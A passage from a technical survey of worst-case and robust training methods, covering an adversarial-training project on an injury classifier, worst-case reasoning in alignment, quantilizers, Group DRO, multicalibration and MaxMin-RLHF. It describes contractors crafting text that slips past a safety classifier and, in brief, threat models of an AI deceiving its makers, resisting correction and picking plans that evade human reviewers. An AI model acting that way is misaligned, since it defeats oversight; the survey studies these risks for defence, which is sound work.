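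The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. They later wrote that they had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them wrote a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent probability of injury. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks.

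They partly blamed how they had defined the catastrophe and rewarded the attackers. Contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping the sentence injurious, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier saw few obvious ones. The boundary was also vague. In one sentence that the final classifier let through, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good last time", which might mean he had been hurt, ill or drunk.

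The broad definition also meant that a small model could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. Such failures are benign in Christiano's sense, and we learn little about malign failures from them. With hindsight, the team would have counted only vivid descriptions of injury and trained the story-writing model itself, so that failing would require some skill. The classifier was tiny by current standards, and a modern model would presumably miss far fewer injuries, but it would not have settled what should count as an injury.

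### Which set each reason supports

People consider worst cases for several reasons, which support different uncertainty sets. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the injury project, distinguished these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) after noticing that he had confused two of them. The right-hand column of the table gives the set that each reason seems to justify.

| Reason for considering the worst case | Set it justifies |
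|---|---|
| An opponent is optimizing against the designer | Everything the opponent could find and do |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | No worst case, only an estimate of how common the bad outcomes are |
| The solution should work in as many circumstances as possible | One simple, pessimistic case that covers all milder ones |
| Effort makes more difference in some scenarios than in others | Scenarios in which success and failure are about equally likely |
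| Many unlikely things all have to go right | A long list of separate, improbable failures |
| People plan too optimistically | No worst case, only a gloomier central estimate |

Strict minimax is justified only when there is an opponent. If a hostile AI is choosing among a million plans and one of them would get past its human reviewers, that plan's rarity doesn't make it safe, because the AI will look for it. The training process may produce a deceptive model, but it doesn't search for one, so the risk depends on what share of the models it might produce are deceptive. Shlegeris had mixed up these two reasons.

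Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but they assume it because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. For the same reason, some alignment researchers develop relaxed adversarial training on the assumption that they have no tools for seeing inside a model.

The argument about effort can favour working on better scenarios as well as worse ones. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra progress then raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times larger when *p* is 50 per cent than when it is 1 or 99 per cent. Optimists should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and pessimists on better ones.

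To illustrate the fifth reason, Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't consider this likely, but guesses there are perhaps a hundred scenarios as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 39 per cent.

These differences affect how a designer can answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If there is an opponent, the designer can reply that the opponent is searching for far-fetched scenarios. If the concern is that most outcomes are bad, the objection is factual, and the two sides should argue about the actual distribution of outcomes.

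### Why the set cannot contain everything

A designer who distrusts every limit might try to include all possible worlds. Let losses run from 0 to 1, and suppose that for every policy π the set 𝒰 contains some world in which π loses 1. Then

$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\pi, w) = 1 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

All policies tie, the careful and the reckless alike.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's essay. No policy is safe if the environment can do anything a computer could do and the oracle judges only what the agent observes. For any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. Christiano had assumed that some policies are safe.

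Savage's regret rule deals with worlds in which every policy fails, because a loss that no choice could have prevented adds no regret. But the uncertainty set also contains worlds in which one policy fails and another succeeds. For example, an agent might have two buttons, where the left is fatal and the right harmless in one world, and the reverse is true in another. Both buttons have the same worst-case regret, so the best the rule can recommend is to toss a coin.

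Shah saw two ways to solve this problem. One is to limit what the environment can do, and the other is to have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. Christiano's essay has elements of both. Christiano suggests calling a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Shah replied that this aims to prevent only the catastrophes an agent could have foreseen, and he wanted the essay to acknowledge that the oracle must be able to identify these.

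The word "plausible" limits the uncertainty set here, as "credible" did in reactor licensing. It also limits the set in *My research methodology*, where Christiano explains how he tests alignment proposals on paper. He tries to tell a plausible story in which the proposal leads to an AI that deceives its makers and resists correction, and he rejects the proposal if he succeeds. He finds this easier in some respects than predicting what usually happens, because a researcher can think up a single failure quickly, work with very simple cases, and avoid guessing how AI will develop. He put the chance of finding a proposal that survives this test at 25 to 50 per cent.

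In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, in terms that no human overseer can follow. He discarded that version because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible, but he kept a revised version with less detailed physics. A story thus leaves the set when it contradicts something known about the world. The rule is sensible, but Christiano concedes that the problem is still very imprecisely stated, partly because nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. Two researchers could therefore apply the rule in good faith and end up with different sets.

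### World-models with enough weight

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use probability to draw the line in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent starts with a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any action. Every model has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of those that predict well. The agent ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them:

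$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

V is the expected reward of policy π if world-model ν is correct. If four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent and β is 0.95, the agent considers the first three.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will very probably never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before. The designers don't have to list the events. Roughly, this works because the evidence cannot rule out a world in which something new is fatal. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ′ be a copy that differs only in giving no reward ever again once a particular event has occurred. Until that event, both predict everything equally well, so their relative probabilities never change. With probability at least 1 − δ, Bayesian updating never reduces the true model to less than δ times its prior, and the same then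 holds for μ′ before the event. The models left out of the set have a combined probability below 1 − β, so μ′ must be in the set if

$$1-\beta \;<\; \delta\, w(\mu')$$

where *w*(μ′) is the prior probability of μ′. With μ′ in the set, any action that would bring about the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent takes a different action or, if every action looks worthless, leaves the decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a system already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

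The designer supplies the list of world-models, their priors, β and the mentor. If the fatal copy has a prior of one in a billion and the designer accepts a 1 per cent risk of losing the guarantee, β has to exceed 0.99999999999. A designer who hasn't thought of the event can't work out the prior of the corresponding model, so in practice β would be a guess. A very high β also makes the agent leave harmless novelties to the mentor for a long time. The guarantee covers only what has no precedent, so if the mentor once does something dangerous without suffering for it, the agent may do it too.

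*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is motivated by the concern that the real world is too complicated to appear on any agent's list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is zero, with the other digits left open. The agent then chooses among policies using a rule much like Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

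Much of the theory is about learning. An agent that updates each distribution separately may abandon a plan it had good reason to make, so in the theory the agent also keeps track of how well the plan would have done in situations that did not arise. This explains how to act consistently on a given set, but the designer still has to supply the hypotheses and their prior weights.

### Quantilizers

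Jessica Taylor proposed a way in 2016 to limit the harm from costs that nobody has specified. The designer begins with a *base distribution* over actions that is already fairly safe, for example what a competent person might do. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. Leaving aside ties, for which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula, the probability of choosing action *x* is

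$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *P* is the base. Now take any cost *c*(*x*) that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top}} \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x} P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

If *q* is 0.01 and the base has an expected cost of one in a million, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds because the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base, the same limit that defines a density-ratio set. Here the uncertainty set contains every non-negative cost function whose average under the base is small enough, including those the designer has never imagined.

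*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates quantilization with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any, while someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad ones. A quantilizer lies between the two, and *q* determines where.

The bound weakens as the number of decisions grows. If each decision has an expected harm of at most 1/10,000, the bound on the total over 10,000 decisions is 1, which is no reassurance if 1 represents a catastrophe. The bound can weaken much faster when harm requires a combination of actions. If each of two actions becomes up to 100 times as likely, the pair can become 10,000 times as likely.

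A smaller *q* makes actions more useful but loosens the bound, and the theory does not determine the right balance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes false. The designer also supplies the threshold in this setting, and the paper leaves open when an agent could adjust it itself.

The base matters even more. The formula works equally well with a uniform distribution over everything a machine could do, but nobody has reason to think that distribution is safe. Records of human behaviour are a better source, but a developer needs many of them. Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to a catastrophe and 0 to everything else. To be 95 per cent confident that the base cost is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million recorded actions with no catastrophes, all taken under conditions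 like those the system will face.

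## Training for the worst-off named group

A quantilizer limits the harm from costs that nobody has listed. But developers who already suspect which cases a model will get wrong can divide the training data into named groups and train the model to do well on whichever group it performs worst on. The usual method is *Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019. The developer chooses the uncertainty set by deciding which groups to name.

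### How Group DRO works

The best-known test of Group DRO uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of land birds on land, so a model can do well by looking only at the background. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*, because it predicts the label in training but may not in use. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

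The developer labels every training image with its group and gives all the groups equal weights. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and raise the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in a step proportional to the group's weight.

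In symbols, if *g* is the chosen group, *q* its weight and ℓ the loss, the updates are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta\,\ell}}{\text{sum of all weights}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

where η and η_θ are step sizes. Suppose η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 1.2 in one group and 0.2 in another. After 20 examples from each, the first group has 88 per cent of their combined weight. As the model improves on that group, its loss falls and its weight stops growing so fast. An earlier algorithm switched entirely to the worst group at each step, which sometimes made training unstable.

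This procedure alone is often not enough. A large network can memorize its training images, so its training loss falls close to zero in every group and Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that a model sorts by hair colour, average-case training and Group DRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly. On new images, both had a *worst-group accuracy* of 41.1 per cent, which is the accuracy on the group they classified least accurately.

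Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong *regularization*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalized large parameter values or stopped training early. The network then makes some errors on the training data, and the objective determines which groups have those errors. The table gives percentages on new Waterbirds images.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
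|---|---|---|
| Average-case, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Average-case, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 93.7 | 90.5 |

The size adjustment adds C/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant the developer tunes. It compensates for the drop in a model's performance from training data to new data, which is usually larger for small groups. Later methods have matched Group DRO's results with fewer group labels, but researchers still use it as a standard comparison.

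### A group left off the list

Group DRO protects only the groups that the developer names. Consider two models and their losses on three groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Worst of A and B | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If the developer names only A and B, Group DRO picks model 2, and C's loss is four times what it would be under model 1. If the developer also names C, Group DRO picks model 1. If the groups are equally large, average-case training also picks model 1, because its average loss is 0.15, compared with 0.22 for model 2. In that case, naming only A and B does more harm than naming no groups.

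Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved a general result about such cases. Take any population divided into two or more groups, and a model that minimizes the average loss. Their Proposition 3.3 says that there is at least one group for which, if the developer leaves it off the list, at least one of the following holds:

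- the average-case model is also optimal for Group DRO on the remaining groups, or
- some model that is optimal for Group DRO on the remaining groups has a higher loss on the omitted group than the average-case model has.

The main idea of the proof is that the average-case model already has the lowest possible average loss, so a model that does better on some groups must do worse on others. If a group does worse under full Group DRO than under average-case training, removing it from the list removes the only limit on its loss.

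The proposition shows only that harm can occur. It concerns at least one group rather than every group, and its first alternative involves no harm. In the example, leaving out C does damage, but leaving out A or B makes no difference because Group DRO still picks model 1.

Gourabathina and colleagues then tested for this harm, first on artificial data with two shortcuts. The shortcut that helped in the named groups led to wrong predictions in an unnamed one. Group DRO gave the unnamed group no weight, and was 6 to 40 percentage points less accurate there than average-case training, depending on the number of named groups and the size of the unnamed one.

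Group DRO did better on real data. In a test on chest X-rays, groups were named by race only, and accuracy was measured for every combination of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6 per cent with Group DRO and 41.7 per cent with average-case training. In a test on toxic online comments, one identity was named at a time, and accuracy was measured on comments about all the identities. Naming only comments that mention Black people raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0 to 66.7 per cent. Average accuracy fell in both tests, by about 8 points on the X-rays and 3 on the comments.

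Overlap between groups probably explains much of the difference. An unnamed group such as Black women is part of the named group of Black patients, so training that helps one is likely to help the other. The artificial data had no such overlap, and Gourabathina and colleagues had deliberately given the groups conflicting shortcuts.

A list of groups can also be useful when its labels are slightly wrong. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the right label and 37.8 per cent with average-case training. Groups that become relevant only later are harder to plan for. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the clinically important groups changed with new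 variants, vaccination and earlier infections.

### Which gaps are acceptable

A developer who has named every relevant group still has to decide how to compare the groups' losses. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) give a small example in which average-case training classifies 97 per cent of the majority and 58 per cent of the minority correctly. With DRO, the figures are 83 and 82 per cent. Whether that is better depends on how much the majority's 14-point drop in accuracy matters relative to the minority's 24-point gain.

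They also prove that DRO is closely related to ordinary training on reweighted data. Let L₁, …, L_K be the average losses on the groups, and suppose DRO settles on a model θ*. Under mild conditions, there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_K adding up to one for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \nabla L_k(\theta^*) = 0$$

When the groups are mixed in the right proportions, the average loss is flat at θ*. If the losses are also convex (bowl-shaped), that flat point is a minimum, so average-case training on the mixture can reach the same model.

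The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the flat point might be a maximum rather than a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case in which DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 but no reweighting does better than 1.0. Słowik and Bottou think this is unlikely in very large networks, and note that the usual DRO algorithms would fail to find such a solution anyway. In practice, they see little difference between running DRO and training on a well-chosen mixture.

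The right mixture is hard to guess, though. Sagawa and colleagues tried weighting each group equally. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent, nearly as good as Group DRO's 91.4 per cent. On the sentence-pair dataset, it gave only 64.8 per cent, below both average-case training at 66.4 per cent and Group DRO at 77.7 per cent.

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Any model that minimizes the loss on some mixture, at least locally, also solves a DRO problem of the form

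$$\min_\theta \max_k \left[L_k(\theta) - r_k\right]$$

The *calibration constants* r₁, …, r_K specify how much loss is acceptable in each group before it counts against the model. Every DRO problem contains such constants, even if the developer never mentions them. Plain Group DRO makes them all equal, and the size adjustment above is another way to set them.

Equal constants can lead to strange choices. Suppose a bad camera blurred some of the photographs, and no model can get its loss on those below 0.30, although 0.02 is achievable on the clear ones. Model X has a loss of 0.32 on the blurred photographs and 0.03 on the clear ones. Model Y has a loss of 0.31 on the blurred photographs and 0.29 on the clear ones. Plain Group DRO picks Y, which is 0.01 better on the blurred photographs and 0.26 worse on the clear ones. If the constants are instead the lowest achievable losses, 0.30 and 0.02,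 the largest excess is 0.02 for X and 0.27 for Y, so the choice is X.

Słowik and Bottou suggest using the lowest achievable losses as constants. This turns the rule into Savage's minimax regret, with groups in place of states. The rule then also doesn't penalize a model for doing badly on a group that no available model serves well, which may be the group people are worried about. So their recommended procedure includes a check before DRO begins.

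1. Identify the groups at risk in the available data.
2. For each group separately, find the best performance that the chosen type of model can achieve.
3. Decide whether those results are acceptable. If they are not, find out why, for instance whether there are too few data or the model is unsuitable, and fix that before using DRO.
4. Use DRO, with the results of step 2 as calibration constants, to train one model that does almost as well on every group.
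5. Deploy the model experimentally and examine the cases it handles worst, looking for a group that the list missed. If there is one, add it and repeat all the steps.

The procedure makes the value judgement explicit in step 3 but includes no method for reaching it. Step 5 addresses the problem of group C, but only after some people have used the system. It also depends on someone learning which answers were wrong and recognizing what they have in common.

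### Fixing one shortcut at a time

Correcting a newly discovered problem can make another one worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when a model has learned several shortcuts, reducing its reliance on one can increase its reliance on others. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, contains car pictures in which both the background and another object give clues to the label.

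Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports results on UrbanCars for Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then a second with extra weight on the first model's errors. The method eliminated the drop in accuracy on pictures with an unusual background, but widened the drop on pictures with an unusual object to 16.4 points.

Alavi's paper explains how this can happen when developers deal with only some of the shortcuts. It studies a remedy that edits training images, for example by swapping backgrounds at random so that they no longer predict the label. A shortcut treated in this way is *covered*. In a simplified linear model, every feature pushes the answer towards one label with a fixed strength *s*, and the model classifies a group correctly when

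$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, helpful}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{uncovered, misleading}} s_j \;>\; 0$$

The core feature, here the car itself, is the one that should decide the answer. Suppose the car has strength 3, the background 4 and the object 2. The table gives the left-hand side of the inequality for each group.

| Group | Nothing covered | Object covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
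| Neither clue misleads | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the object misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Covering the object makes the model fail when only the background misleads, because the car and the object together outweighed the background but the car alone does not. The lowest figure in the column still rises, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as developers cover more shortcuts, even though accuracy in a particular group can. Developers also don't have to cover every shortcut. Here they need to cover only the background, because the car outweighs the object.

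The guarantee applies to edits that remove a shortcut's connection to the label. It doesn't extend to naming more groups in Group DRO, where naming only A and B gave a higher worst loss than naming none.

Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering either shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other was misleading, from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent with the background covered and from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent with the watermark covered. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent with neither covered to 93.4 with only the background covered, 85.8 with only the watermark covered, and 98.2 with both covered.

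Another experiment added eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, to pictures of cats and dogs. Training a model to ignore four of them reduced its accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading, so the training did not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general.

Edits can also introduce errors. On the bird photographs, Alavi covered only one shortcut, the background, and let 5 per cent of the edited images show the wrong kind of bird under the original label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Someone therefore has to check that edited examples still fit their labels, and the theory suggests that a developer who covers fewer shortcuts can tolerate fewer bad edits.

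When there are many shortcuts, a named group can also lack training images. In a test with four shortcuts, each agreed with the label in 95 per cent of 8,000 training images. If the shortcuts vary independently, all four disagree with the label in about six images per million, so that group probably has no training images. A developer could name the group, but Group DRO would have no examples of it to train on. In this test, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when edits covered all four shortcuts.

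### Shifts that group methods do not fix

Shortcuts are only one reason a model can fail a group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. It distinguished four kinds of shift, using *attribute* to mean a feature such as a background or a patient's sex.

| Kind of shift | Example | Did the methods improve worst-group accuracy? |
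|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Backgrounds predict the label in training but not in use | Yes |
| Attribute imbalance | Training data include few older patients | No |
| Class imbalance | Training data include few sick patients | Yes |
| Attribute generalization | Training data include no children, but the system will treat them | No |

These results are for models trained without attribute labels, so methods that need groups used the classes instead. This makes the results weaker evidence about Group DRO with a good list of groups. But even a perfect list would help little with the last kind of shift, because Group DRO can't measure the loss on a group that has no training data.

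Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, such as precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct). Worst-group accuracy can also be misleading if the groups are poorly drawn. Gourabathina and colleagues used a registry of heart patients from 15 countries to predict deaths in hospital, which occurred in 3.6 per cent of cases. The table gives results for models trained without group labels.

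| Training | Share of deaths predicted | Worst group by age and sex | Worst group by age, sex and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| Rebalanced between deaths and survivals | 68.9% | 71.8% | 62.4% |

The average-case model predicts that nearly everyone will survive, which is right for most people of any age and sex. It therefore looks like the better model when patients are grouped by age and sex, although it misses almost every death. Grouping them by outcome as well makes it look like the worse model.

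### Inferring the groups from errors

Because groups are easy to draw badly, some researchers have tried to find them with an algorithm. Many such methods first train an ordinary model and check which examples it gets wrong. If the model has learned to rely on backgrounds, it should mostly misclassify birds in unusual places, and a second round of training can concentrate on those.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can do this in general without further information. Its example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of the pictures, and its colour in 85 per cent. At least two explanations fit these data.

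| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Feature to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 75% in both sources | 80% in one source, 90% in the other | Shape |
| Explanation 2 | 80% in one source, 70% in the other | 85% in both sources | Colour |

If half the pictures come from each source and nobody has recorded which, the two explanations produce the same mixture of pictures and labels. An algorithm given only this mixture can't determine which feature will remain reliable. Lin and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises for any such data, because some other process with different reliable features would produce the same distribution.

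The experiment used a separate dataset for each explanation and tested models on a new source, in which the unreliable feature agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. A method that infers the sources from a first model's errors had an accuracy of 67.2 per cent when shape was the reliable feature, but 17.8 per cent when colour was the reliable feature. A method that was given the sources had an accuracy of 66.4 per cent for shape and 84.7 per cent for colour.

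Methods that infer groups therefore depend on an assumption, usually that the first model relies on the wrong feature. This assumption holds for many standard datasets. Gourabathina and colleagues developed a method that adjusts a trained model where its errors are concentrated. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1 to 90.1 per cent. It would presumably do less well on data where the first model relied on the right feature.

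Some methods also use group labels less obviously. Just Train Twice doesn't need them for training, but its developers used them to choose its settings and reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 48.3 per cent, below the 57.6 per cent of average-case training.

The additional information can be as ordinary as the date or location of each example, which Lin and colleagues show can be enough if the unreliable feature varies with it. Alavi's method uses the general knowledge of a language model, which compares descriptions of another model's mistakes with descriptions of its confident successes and suggests what might be misleading it. On UrbanCars, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20 to 94 per cent when the method could choose from a library of suitable edits prepared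 by people. It reached 72 per cent when it had to generate the edits itself.

### Covering every group in a computable class

Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced *multicalibration* in 2018. It lets a developer choose a whole class of groups instead of a few, so nobody has to guess which groups the model serves badly. Each group is defined by a rule that a computer can apply to the recorded data. With 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 1,800 groups defined by one or two of them, such as smokers or smokers without diabetes.

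A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 20 per cent, the event happens 20 per cent of the time. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group *S* in the class, for every predicted probability *v*:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - p(x) \;\big|\; x \in S,\; p(x) = v\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

where *p*(*x*) is the prediction, *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and α is the permitted error. The developer usually exempts combinations of group and prediction that contain too few cases to measure.

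Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20 per cent risk of a disease, and 200 of them develop it. The model looks well calibrated. But if 100 of these patients are smokers without diabetes, and 50 of them fall ill, the true risk for this subgroup is 50 per cent. The algorithm searches for such discrepancies and corrects the predictions, here from 20 to 50 per cent.

The process has to end, because each correction reduces the model's mean squared error. If a correction affects a share *m* of all cases and changes their predictions by *d* to match the observed rate, the error falls by *m* × *d*². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so if every correction affects at least 1 per cent of cases and changes predictions by at least 0.05, the process ends after at most 40,000 corrections.

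The developer still chooses the class of groups, the permitted error and the smallest group that counts. A richer class protects more groups but can make the search for discrepancies very hard. The class can't include groups defined by facts the data doesn't record, such as command of English in the census data from Puerto Rico. A calibrated model may still be inaccurate. If it gives everyone in a group the group's average risk, it is calibrated for that group, but its predictions don't distinguish the members who will fall ill from those who won't.

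Multicalibration also applies to the population that supplied the data, and it does not identify which features will remain reliable. In the coloured-digits example, when shape and colour point to the same label, that label is correct 94 per cent of the time. A predictor that gives the label a probability of 94 per cent is calibrated for each of those combinations. If shape is the reliable feature, and colour agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time in a new source, that label is correct 25 per cent of the time.

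## Worst-case training when people's preferences differ

Multicalibration and Group DRO assume that every case has a correct label, such as whether a patient falls ill. But people choosing between two chatbot responses can disagree without anyone being mistaken. A developer who wants one model to serve them all has to decide whose preferences belong in the uncertainty set and how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

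### One reward for everybody

Developers often train language models on such choices by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

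Finally, they train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with.

A single set of scores can only reflect the average annotator. If ten annotators in eleven prefer long answers and the eleventh prefers short ones, the best-fitting scores predict that the long answer wins 91 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write long answers for everyone. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with two simulated groups of annotators. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, which is worse than chance for the minority. They also proved a lower bound on how much worse off a group is than it would be with a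 model trained for it alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators falls.

### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF began a line of work that uses worst-case training to handle disagreement between people. Annotators are rarely labeled by group, so the method infers the groups from their choices.

1. Decide how many clusters of annotators there are, and start a reward model for each.
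2. Put each annotator in the cluster whose reward model best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own cluster's choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle.
4. Compute the language model's average score under each reward model, and find the lowest.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that score, and return to step 4.

If π is the language model's policy, meaning how likely it is to give each answer, and *u* is a cluster, the objective is

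$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the main test, GPT-4 played 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of clusters to two. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right cluster. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The researchers used three pairs of groups and 50 prompts.

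| Training | Pair 1: A | B | Pair 2: A | B | Pair 3: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, ten A to one B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal groups. Group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points, but with 50 prompts the smaller gains could be chance. Group A lost nothing, so these tests give little evidence about what happens when helping one group hurts another.

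Step 4 is also a problem because the comparisons can't determine which cluster has the lowest average score. If we add 5 to every score in one cluster, the formula above still predicts the same choices. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each reward model, which has the same effect as setting Słowik and Bottou's calibration constants.

### What later methods put in the set

Many later methods use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lists several robust versions. One from 2024 applies Group DRO to named groups, and two from 2025 put a Wasserstein or KL ball around the whole distribution of preference data. Jian and Yang's own method, from October 2026, uses three uncertainty sets, each with its own radius. The first allows the groups' shares to change, the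 second allows the prompts within each group to shift, and the third allows up to a fraction ρ of the recorded choices to be reversed.

The set of labels has a simple effect. Let *m* be the log-odds that the model gives to the recorded choice. When *m* is positive, the worst-case loss is

$$(1-\rho)\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\log(1+e^{m})$$

which is lowest at *m* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.1, the model aims to be 90 per cent sure of each recorded choice. At 0.5 or above it aims to be indifferent, but at no radius does it switch to the other answer. This protects against overconfidence without doing much for the people who disagree.

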